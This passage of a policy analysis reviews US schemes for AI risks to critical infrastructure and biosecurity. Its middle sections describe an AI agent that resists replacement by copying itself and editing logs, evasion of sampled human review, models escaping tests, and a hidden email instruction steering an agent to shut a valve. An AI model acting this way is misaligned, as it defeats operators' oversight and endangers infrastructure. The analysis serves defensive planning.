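Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, share Callahan's central judgment. They conclude that abilities once limited to state programs are increasingly available to others, and that the same advances lower the barriers to both innovation and misuse. They attribute this partly to AI and partly to laboratory automation and cheaper DNA synthesis and sequencing, so the danger could grow even if chatbots stopped improving.

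This agreement comes from expert analysis, so it adds less to the evidence on uplift than a second trial would. The Harvard report is more useful for its plan. Its chapter on prevention covers much the same areas as the DHS recommendations, including general AI models, biological data, specialized tools and laboratories. Separate chapters cover detecting an outbreak, finding out who caused it, responding and recovering.

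Callahan's office worked on the period before an attack, which she called "left of boom", and pathway defeat is part of that work. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want to make an attack less worthwhile by limiting the harm it could do. Good disease monitoring and a fast supply of vaccines would also help in a natural outbreak, so the money would be useful even if no attack ever came. But they would do little against a chemical attack that kills within minutes.

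The RAND report that the Post cites gives another reason to prepare for failure. It found that biological attackers have a significant advantage because they can try several times, while the authorities have to deal with every threat.

### What became of the recommendations

The recommendations lost much of their political support when President Trump revoked the executive order behind them. DHS also abolished the AI Safety and Security Board, which the report had named as a channel for sharing information.

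Supplier screening is the clearest public test of the government's commitment. In 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy designed to make companies screen buyers of genetic components that could help someone create a biological agent. The Post reports that experts widely consider this a basic part of the country's defenses. Callahan's office also favored this sort of customer check, which comes at a stage when a refusal can delay an attacker and attract attention.

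Trump ordered a revised version of the policy by August 2025, but it had not appeared a year later. A White House official told the Post that the Biden policy was inadequate and technically limited, and that the administration was working to strengthen it. The old policy's status was in doubt in the meantime, though a better policy could be worth a delay.

Expertise inside the White House also declined. Three former officials told the Post anonymously that as many as 30 people there worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term, and that at times after Trump returned, nobody worked on it full-time. The administration shut a health security unit at the National Security Council and removed all the staff from the White House pandemic office. Federal biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly the next year, according to the Council on Strategic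 Risks.

### The closure of the weapons office

Congress then agreed to the administration's proposal to dismantle the office that had written the report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). The U.S. Congress' *Homeland Security and Further Additional Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) lets DHS move the office's functions and money to other parts of the department, and gives effect to an explanatory statement that sets out which parts receive them.

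The amounts below come from that statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, added up for each recipient.

| New home | Millions of dollars | Main functions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 216.7 | Training, support for cities, biological programs |
| DHS headquarters | 57.2 | Risk assessment, planning for detection, monitoring of biological threats |
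| Science and Technology Directorate | 54.4 | Research and development |
| Customs and Border Protection | 42.1 | Radiation scanners and other detectors |
| Transportation Security Administration, Coast Guard and Secret Service | 4.6 | Portable and handheld detectors |

The total is about $375 million, so most of the office's practical work could continue. No line in the statement's table is specifically for AI. The follow-up to the 2024 report seems to belong with risk assessment, which went to the DHS policy office.

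DHS must also appoint a senior civil servant to coordinate work on these weapons across the department. Congress gave the department 90 days to explain how it would avoid any "degradation" of the old office's work, which suggests that legislators saw that risk.

In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a post on a specialist blog about chemical security, Coyle (2026) says parts of the reorganization make sense. Border officers use the radiation scanners, and the emergency management agency already runs much of the department's training. But Coyle expects that replacing an assistant secretary with a coordinator will greatly reduce the influence of this work within DHS. That matters for the 2024 recommendations because DHS could carry out few of them alone and needed someone to persuade AI companies, universities and other agencies to cooperate.

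Callahan, who left in 2025, had argued against the closure in *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill. She wrote that the office cost less than 1% of the DHS budget and built relationships that equipment could not replace. In Seattle, for example, the committees overseeing its program to detect airborne biological attacks were the only place where public health and public safety leaders met regularly. She credited that group with the first detection of COVID-19 in the United States, although the program was meant to detect something else.

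She was defending her own former office, and her example shows the value of regular meetings more than that of a particular agency, since another part of DHS could organize them. The AI work may be harder to move because it depended on a few people who understood the weapons and knew the developers. In July 2024 Callahan said her staff were working on a plan to implement the report, but those staff no longer work in the same office.

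Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), an October commentary tagged with Callahan's name, extends the criticism to the government as a whole and calls for rebuilding federal AI expertise immediately. This follows from her approach in 2024, because even if the government leaves most of the testing to developers, it still needs people who can write the standards and tell whether a company has met them.

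### Moves to rebuild

The administration has begun to reverse some of its cuts. It revived the White House pandemic office in the spring of 2026, when Ebola was spreading in Africa. Officials also became more willing to oversee AI models before their release because that spring's models could break into computer networks. By August, OpenAI had held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. Politico reported that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official.

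These moves show more interest, but experience is harder to restore. The Post's sources said the White House had been relying on a small, changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance. Paul Friedrichs, who led the pandemic office under Biden, said the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. He and the other former officials had worked in the system Trump dismantled, so they probably preferred it, although some had served under both presidents.

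The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (September 2026) was still urging Trump to restore White House capacity and update the national strategies on biological threats. Callahan's office had asked for such plans to include AI more than two years earlier.

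## What the two schemes leave out

Executive Order 14110 listed three dangers from the most capable AI models: they might help non-experts make CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". DHS covered the first in its CBRN report and the second in its category of attacks using AI, but neither scheme has a heading for models that evade human control.

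Other risks are missing or hard to place. Many sectors may come to rely on the same few models, and data centers put new strains on the power grid. The CBRN report also left some threats for others to address.

### AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Loss of control could also happen on a smaller scale, at a single plant.

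Suppose a water utility uses an AI agent to plan maintenance. The developer trained the agent by rewarding it for finishing long jobs. An agent can't finish a job once it has been shut down, so this one learned to avoid shutdown, though no one told it to. When the utility plans to replace it, the agent copies itself onto the plant's backup server and edits the logs to hide this. A month later, the main control server fails and the backup is too full to start, although no one has attacked the utility.

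CISA's 2023 definition of failures in AI design and implementation seems to cover this. According to GAO, the definition includes inadequate planning or structure that causes "unintended behavior harmful to critical infrastructure". The agent's behavior was unintended, and its training was inadequate.

The safeguards do have one, because most checks for failures assume that a system's errors have nothing to do with the checks. Suppose the utility's staff review one in ten of the agent's actions, and 20 of its actions in a month are harmful. If the harmful actions are as likely to be reviewed as any others, the chance of catching at least one is

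1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

If the agent can predict which actions the staff will review, it can behave well in those, and the chance of catching it misbehaving falls to zero. The utility would have to choose the actions at random afterward, from logs that the agent cannot edit. The review would then work like a fraud audit rather than an engineer's usual check of a pump.

Some models already have part of this ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a 90-day trial with no problems would be weaker evidence about such a model than about a simple pump scheduler.

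The same report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but it drew on evidence published before December 2025. In 2026, frontier models escaped from test environments and hacked live systems on the internet, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. An escape is less serious than a full loss of control if the developer can still shut the model down, but these escapes are a good reason to give loss of control its own heading now, even if leaving it out was reasonable in 2024.

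### When the system belongs to a developer

Suppose a model escapes from a test at an AI company and breaks into the water utility's network to use its computers. The utility has no AI of its own. CISA's definition of failures does not specify whose AI has to fail, so this could still count as a failure. But the utility can't retrain the model or switch it off.

An operator that doesn't use AI largely avoids AI failures, but this case is an exception. To the utility it would look like an attack using AI, though no person would be using the AI. A second login step and a well-divided network would help against it in the same way. However, the usual weighing of risk and gain would be a poor guide to the attacker's behavior, because an escaped model might take computing power instead of demanding a ransom, and the threat of arrest would not deter it. A small utility could therefore be as attractive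 a target as a large one if its computers were easier to break into.

The developer could know about the escape hours before the utility does, so an early warning might be the most useful safeguard. DHS's roles framework recommends sharing information but can't require it.

The best defense of DHS is that the executive order gave this problem to a different department. Section 4.2 told the Department of Commerce to require developers of the most capable models to report how they protected their models' weights and how they tested for safety, including whether a model could replicate itself or spread. Section 4.3 gave DHS the task of addressing the use of AI in the infrastructure sectors. Given this division, DHS had little reason to tell infrastructure operators, such as water utilities, about developers' experiments.

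The division ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A June 2026 executive order assigns some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but it does not create a licensing system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says developers can choose to give the government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting the head of CISA and others. This gives CISA some influence over developers' models for the first time.

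### Many operators, few models

A handful of companies build the large, general-purpose foundation models on which other companies base their AI products. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a weakness in one such model can spread to everything built on it. The report cites NIST's term for this, "algorithmic monoculture", an analogy to a field planted with a single crop.

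A monoculture can be dangerous even if no individual operator's risk goes up. Suppose ten operators use ten different models, and each model has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault this year. The chance that all ten operators are hit this year is

0.01^10 = 10^−20

which is effectively zero. If they all use the same model, the chance is 1%. On average, 0.1 operators a year have a serious fault in either case, and each would report the same 1% risk to its sector agency. DHS could collect perfect assessments from all ten and still not see the difference, unless it also asked which model each one used.

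CISA looked for risks that cross sectors when it merged the 17 assessments, and DHS's roles framework has a level for harm across several sectors. The scheme can therefore include shared dependence on one company's model, but the information needed to find it is missing, because an operator may not know which company's model is inside a product it bought. The inventory that CISA recommended in 2025 would help if suppliers also had to name the models they use.

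An operator can depend on AI it has never bought. In a 2025 survey cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 51% of professional software developers used AI tools every day. If a popular coding assistant tends to introduce a particular flaw, that flaw could end up in control software at plants that don't use AI themselves. In another survey, by the security company Aikido, 20% of organizations had experienced serious vulnerabilities because of AI-generated code. Aikido sells tools for finding such flaws, so its figure might be too high.

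Backup systems protect against only some shared faults. Suppose a utility runs its AI model at two data centers, each with an independent 1% chance of being out of service. The chance that both are out is 0.01%, but a fault in the model will appear at both sites. A second model from another developer would help more, although the two might make some of the same mistakes because the leading developers' training data overlap substantially. A mechanical float switch will not share those mistakes because it does not depend on training data.

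### Attacks on data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers that can run AI. The report also says that protesters and anti-AI groups in the United States have launched homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside data centers.

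DHS's category of attacks on AI systems includes interruption of service, so it can cover a drone attack on a data center if an AI system there supports critical infrastructure. The category again leaves out the responsible party. A hospital that loses its AI service can return to manual work, but it can't defend a data center against drones.

An attacker might be able to disable an AI data center without hitting it directly. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the substations and large transformers that supply AI data centers are often lightly guarded, and a transformer can take months or years to replace. Most AI data centers have only short-term backup power. Their internet traffic also passes through a small number of exchange points, and even a site with its own power can't serve customers if someone cuts its fiber links.

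These dependencies can form a loop. Suppose an attack destroys a transformer, and a data center shuts down when its backup power runs out. A bank, a hospital and a grid operator all lose the same AI model. The grid operator had been using the model to decide which lines to restore first, so grid repairs slow down and the data center stays offline longer. Each organization could have written a sound assessment of its own AI without noticing the loop.

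This risk lies mostly in the future. The American Security Project reports that 60% of US infrastructure operators have adopted AI, but that figure includes uses an operator could do without for weeks. Cloud companies can also move some work to other regions, and the grid operator in the example could break the loop cheaply by printing its restoration plan and practicing it.

### AI as a seventeenth sector

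Both reports recommend that the president add a sector to the 16 on the federal list. American Security Project would limit it to AI data centers. Americans for Responsible Innovation would include models, chips and the services that deliver AI to customers, and wants CISA to lead.

CISA's framework has four tests for a new sector. The table compares the case made in *The Invisible Backbone* with the main doubts.

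| Test | Case for an AI sector | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Its assets provide common functions | Models, chips and data centers together produce AI services | Many of these assets already fall under information technology, communications or manufacturing |
| Disrupting it would cause debilitating harm | Government, the military and private industry rely on a few models | Many operators could still manage without AI |
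| Existing arrangements do not manage its risks | No authority covers AI's risks on the scale of its use | CISA can now add AI companies to existing sectors |
| It would benefit from coordination | Companies and government could share intelligence and set standards | CISA has lost about a third of its staff |

The White House rejected two earlier candidates for new sectors, space and the bioeconomy, in April 2024. Officials said that space was already part of too many sectors for a separate one to make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has unique risks, such as poisoned training data and stolen model weights, and that space already had regulators.

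The reply works better for the bioeconomy than for space. The officials' stated reason for not making space a sector was that it was spread across the other sectors, and Americans for Responsible Innovation describes AI similarly. If that counted against space, it should count against AI too, unless the lack of a regulator outweighs it.

Two former officials gave CyberScoop more practical objections. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure risk at DHS, predicted a turf war over which agency would lead, since the Commerce and Treasury departments now have prominent roles in AI policy. He also pointed to ANCHOR-CI, a program DHS introduced in July 2026 that lets CISA quickly call meetings about new threats and place individual companies in existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, who once ran the CISA center that produced the three categories, said the current sectors were "all over the place" in how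 they function, so copying their arrangements for AI would guarantee little. He did not yet know whether ANCHOR-CI would be better than the system it replaced.

Both men expected at least some AI companies to count as critical infrastructure eventually, and neither opposed covering them. They disagreed with the nonprofit mainly about how to do it.

DHS's scheme would change mainly because AI developers would themselves become owners and operators. An escaped model would then be a failure in the developer's own sector, and the guidelines would be addressed to a company that could fix it. Placing the companies in the information technology sector would have nearly the same effect, with less argument over who is in charge. In either case, the developers would need duties suited to their work, such as warning other sectors about an escape.

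### Strain on the grid and water supply

Data centers can also disturb infrastructure even when their AI works perfectly. Suppose a grid is supplying 20,000 megawatts, including 100 megawatts to each of 15 data centers. Lightning strikes a power line and the voltage dips briefly. All 15 data centers switch to backup power to protect their servers, and 1,500 megawatts of demand disappears at once. The grid's generators are now producing about 8% too much power. If some shut down to avoid damage, the grid can go from a surplus to a shortage within seconds.

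Something like the first part has happened. According to the American Security Project, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, found in September 2025 that modeling and operating rules for large data centers were inadequate. Months later, data centers began disconnecting unexpectedly from the grids that serve the eastern states and Texas.

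Calling this a failure in AI design would be a stretch. The April 2024 guidelines cover unintended consequences, but this one comes from the building's electrical equipment and would be the same if the servers were processing payrolls instead of running AI. The event could become an attack if an intruder deliberately switched computing work on and off, which American Security Project says could change one facility's demand by more than 100 megawatts.

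Growth in ordinary demand is even harder to place. A large data center can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. The town in the earlier pump example used 200,000 gallons an hour when its scheduler worked well, or 4.8 million a day. If a data center that used this much moved in, the combined demand of 9.8 million gallons a day would exceed the 9.6 million that the town's pumps can deliver. The tank would run dry even though nobody had attacked the town and no AI had failed.

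Other institutions arguably already handle such problems. A water utility can refuse a connection it can't supply, and NERC's findings led to changes in how grid operators model and monitor large data centers. Adding electricity demand to a list of AI risks could duplicate this work. But the federal government is promoting both AI and a reliable power supply, so it should compare plans for AI growth with the grid's ability to support that growth.

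### Haste and lost skills

Competition can weaken many safeguards at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the pace of AI development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk. Some governments encourage this. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His memo was about military AI, but the department also has to assess AI risks in the defense industrial base, one of the 16 sectors, because it is that sector's lead agency.

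The pump scheduler's trial shows how much haste can cost. After 90 safe days, the utility could rule out, with 95% confidence, a daily chance of an unsafe schedule above about 3.3%. If a deadline cuts the trial to 10 days, the same calculation gives

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

The scheduler may be no worse than before, but the utility knows far less about it. If the tank later ran dry, an investigator would record inadequate testing at one utility. If 40 utilities cut their trials in the same year because of the same subsidy deadline, the 40 reports might not mention the deadline.

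Adopting AI quickly can be justified, because a utility that waits a year to adopt a tool that detects intruders is more exposed to them during that year. The DHS categories are little help in weighing this, because they cover harm from AI but not harm from adopting it too slowly.

Lost skills are closer to a risk DHS already lists, over-reliance, which is part of its category of failures. The evidence has become stronger since 2024. In one clinical study, doctors were about 6% worse at finding tumors without AI after several months of working with it. In a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. Neither study took place in a control room, where operators work under different pressures, but both effects seem likely there too.

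A small loss of skill becomes serious when many utilities need the skill on the same day. Suppose 95 of 100 utilities can run their pumps by hand, and years of automation reduce that to 80. If one utility loses its AI, it can probably run its pumps by hand, and if it can't, a neighbor can send help. If all 100 lose the same model at once, 20 need help instead of five, and their neighbors are busy with their own pumps. No single utility would have much reason to report its decline in skill, so a sector agency would have to look for it, perhaps by running a joint drill.

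### What the CBRN report set aside

The companion scheme omits radiological and nuclear threats, which Callahan's office left to the Department of Energy. The executive order had told that department to build tools for testing whether AI could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats.

The order's list for those tools did not mention radiological threats, although Callahan suggested to Nover that the Energy Department's classified report would cover them. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material, for example with ordinary explosives, and does not rely on the physics of a nuclear bomb. The material might come from a hospital or a factory. DHS's guidelines address people like the staff who guard it, but most of those staff could not read a classified report.

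This gap is probably less serious than it looks. An attacker's main obstacle is obtaining the material, which security rules protected long before chatbots became a concern. AI might help an attacker place a fraudulent order or fake an identity, but the defenses against social engineering would apply. A short public summary for hospitals could have included this without revealing anything dangerous.

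Openly published (open-weight) models are a bigger omission. The executive order counted a model as dangerous even if its developer had added safeguards. In notes published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre explained that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training can remove such safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers can't recall open-weight models and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring.

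Callahan's point that a model's contents matter more than its openness holds at release but is less convincing afterward. Suppose a developer discovers in March that a model it released in January can help with a toxin. The developer can block those answers the same day if the model runs only on its own servers, but if thousands of people have downloaded it, the old version will remain available as long as anyone keeps a copy.

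Neither DHS nor a hospital could change that, so the best response is to strengthen the later barriers. The CBRN report recommended this, for instance through checks on customers and protection for people who report suspicious work. Although open models were not the report's focus, its advice about suppliers is therefore more useful against them than its advice about testing.

### Mixed cases

Some events fit several categories. In July 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, and inserted malicious instructions into the official product. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the affected extension had 964,000 installations and that only a syntax error prevented the code from running. The assistant was first the target, and would have become the attacker's tool if the instructions had worked. The flaw was also a supply-chain weakness, which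 DHS lists under failures.

The table applies CISA's definitions to this case and four others, which are invented or simplified.

| Event | Attack using AI | Attack on an AI system | Failure in design or implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Amazon Q tampering | Yes, if the instructions had run | Yes | Yes, in the supply chain |
| An intruder's AI agent searches for readings that fool a utility's detector | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if testing was poor |
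| A hidden instruction in an email makes a supplier's AI agent shut a customer's valve | Yes, from the customer's side | Yes, from the supplier's side | Yes, if the agent had needless access |
| A drone hits a data center that a hospital relies on | Only if AI helped the attacker | Yes | No |
| A model escapes from a test and enters a utility's network | No, because nobody is using it | No | Yes, at the developer |

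When one AI attacks another, the first two labels are both useful. The utility can slow the intruder's agent by limiting how often anyone can query the detector, and it can use adversarial training to make the detector harder to fool.

Because the categories overlap, agencies can count the same incident more than once. If 30 of 100 incidents belong to two categories and the rest to one, the category totals add up to 130. DHS could avoid confusion by publishing the number of incidents as well as the category totals. It should also ask who owned each AI system involved, because otherwise the supplier and the customer in the valve case might report the same event as two unrelated ones.

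Neither scheme fully covers another kind of mixed case, such as an intruder using AI to break into a chemical plant and open a valve on a chlorine tank. Under the guidelines, this is an attack using AI, and the result would resemble a chemical attack. But most of the barriers in the CBRN report would not apply, because the intruder has not designed or bought any chemical. The main defense would be the plant's ordinary safety equipment. CISA and the weapons office were both part of DHS, so they could easily have covered this case in a joint exercise.

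### How other schemes divide the risks

NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) sets out a cybersecurity scheme with three headings. Secure means protecting an organization's AI systems, Defend means using AI to protect the organization, and Thwart means resisting attackers who use AI. In December 2025, NIST planned to publish a fuller draft during 2026.

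The Department of Energy used four categories in its initial risk assessment for energy infrastructure: unintentional failures of AI, attacks against AI, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. The first three closely match DHS's categories. The fourth separates out supply-chain problems, which DHS had counted as failures whether they came from a supplier's honest mistake or from deliberate sabotage.

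The International AI Safety Report covers the risks that general-purpose AI poses to society as a whole. It groups them into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks that come from the wide deployment of AI. Loss of control has its own section under malfunctions.

| Risk | DHS guidelines | Megas and colleagues | DOE | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers using AI | Own category | Thwart | Own category | Malicious use |
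| Attacks on AI systems | Own category | Secure | Own category | No heading among its risks |
| Ordinary AI failures | Own category | Outside its scope unless they affect cybersecurity | Own category | Malfunctions |
| Compromised supply chain | Under failures | Secure | Own category | No heading among its risks |
| Loss of control | No heading | No heading | No heading | Own section |
| Pressures from wide use of AI | No heading | No heading | No heading | Systemic risks |

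No scheme in the table has a heading for every risk. NIST's draft covers intruders at length but has little on failures such as a utility's forecast going wrong in a hard freeze. The International AI Safety Report covers loss of control, but its list of risks has no heading for a poisoned detector. Its systemic risks could in principle include dependence on a few models, but its two sections on systemic risks are about jobs and human autonomy.

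One clear advantage of NIST's draft is that it treats defensive uses of AI as part of the same problem. Megas and colleagues also expect the headings to overlap. For example, knowing how attackers use AI helps an organization decide how to secure its own systems. DHS listed beneficial uses of AI separately from the risks, so an operator has to make the connection between a new detection tool and the dangers of relying on it.

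*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, treats "critical system risks" as a separate category. It finds that these risks, along with crime and threats to reliable information, are already more pronounced than other frontier risks in models' capabilities, real incidents and the places where people use AI. A category based on where harm occurs avoids disputes about cause, but it can't replace the DHS categories, because an operator choosing safeguards needs to know whether to expect an intruder, a bad forecast or both.

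### Limiting the scheme to what operators can act on

DHS could defend most of these omissions by saying that a guide for operators should cover only what operators can act on. A water utility with 12 employees can't prevent a model from escaping, protect a data center abroad or slow a race between AI companies. Reading about these risks would leave its staff less time for tasks such as changing default passwords. This argument is serious because small operators already struggle with the number of frameworks they are supposed to read.

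But CISA did not apply that rule strictly to its own categories. Operators can't stop criminals from using AI either, yet CISA included attacks using AI because operators can limit the damage. An escaped model would qualify for the same reason, since the utility can keep it away from the pumps. The failure of a model that many operators share would also qualify, because each operator can keep a way to work without it.

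Other gaps concern risks that a single infrastructure operator can do little about. A utility can refuse to cut short its own trial of an AI system, but it can't stop other companies from rushing to keep up with competitors. It has no use for advice about designing nuclear weapons, and it can't tell from its own records whether half the country's hospitals and banks depend on the same model.

The categories had a second audience, the federal agencies that assessed whole sectors. Those agencies can address problems that a single operator can't, for instance by asking suppliers which models they use, running joint drills or proposing rules for developers. A guide for utilities can reasonably omit shared dependence and the growth of data centers, but those omissions are much harder to justify in a national assessment that uses the same headings.

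DHS could therefore keep the operators' guide short by adding only a few questions. One might ask whether the plant could run for a week if its AI service stopped for every customer at once. Another might ask what an AI system that nobody controlled could reach from the office network. Operators could answer these questions without settling any argument about AI's goals. In November 2026 an alliance of infrastructure operators gave chief executives similar advice and described recent technology outages as a preview of a chaotic future (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*).

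The federal agencies would need a longer list that includes loss of control, shared dependence and pressures that build up gradually. Someone would also need to review all their answers together, because a fault that threatens ten sectors can look like a 1% risk in each.
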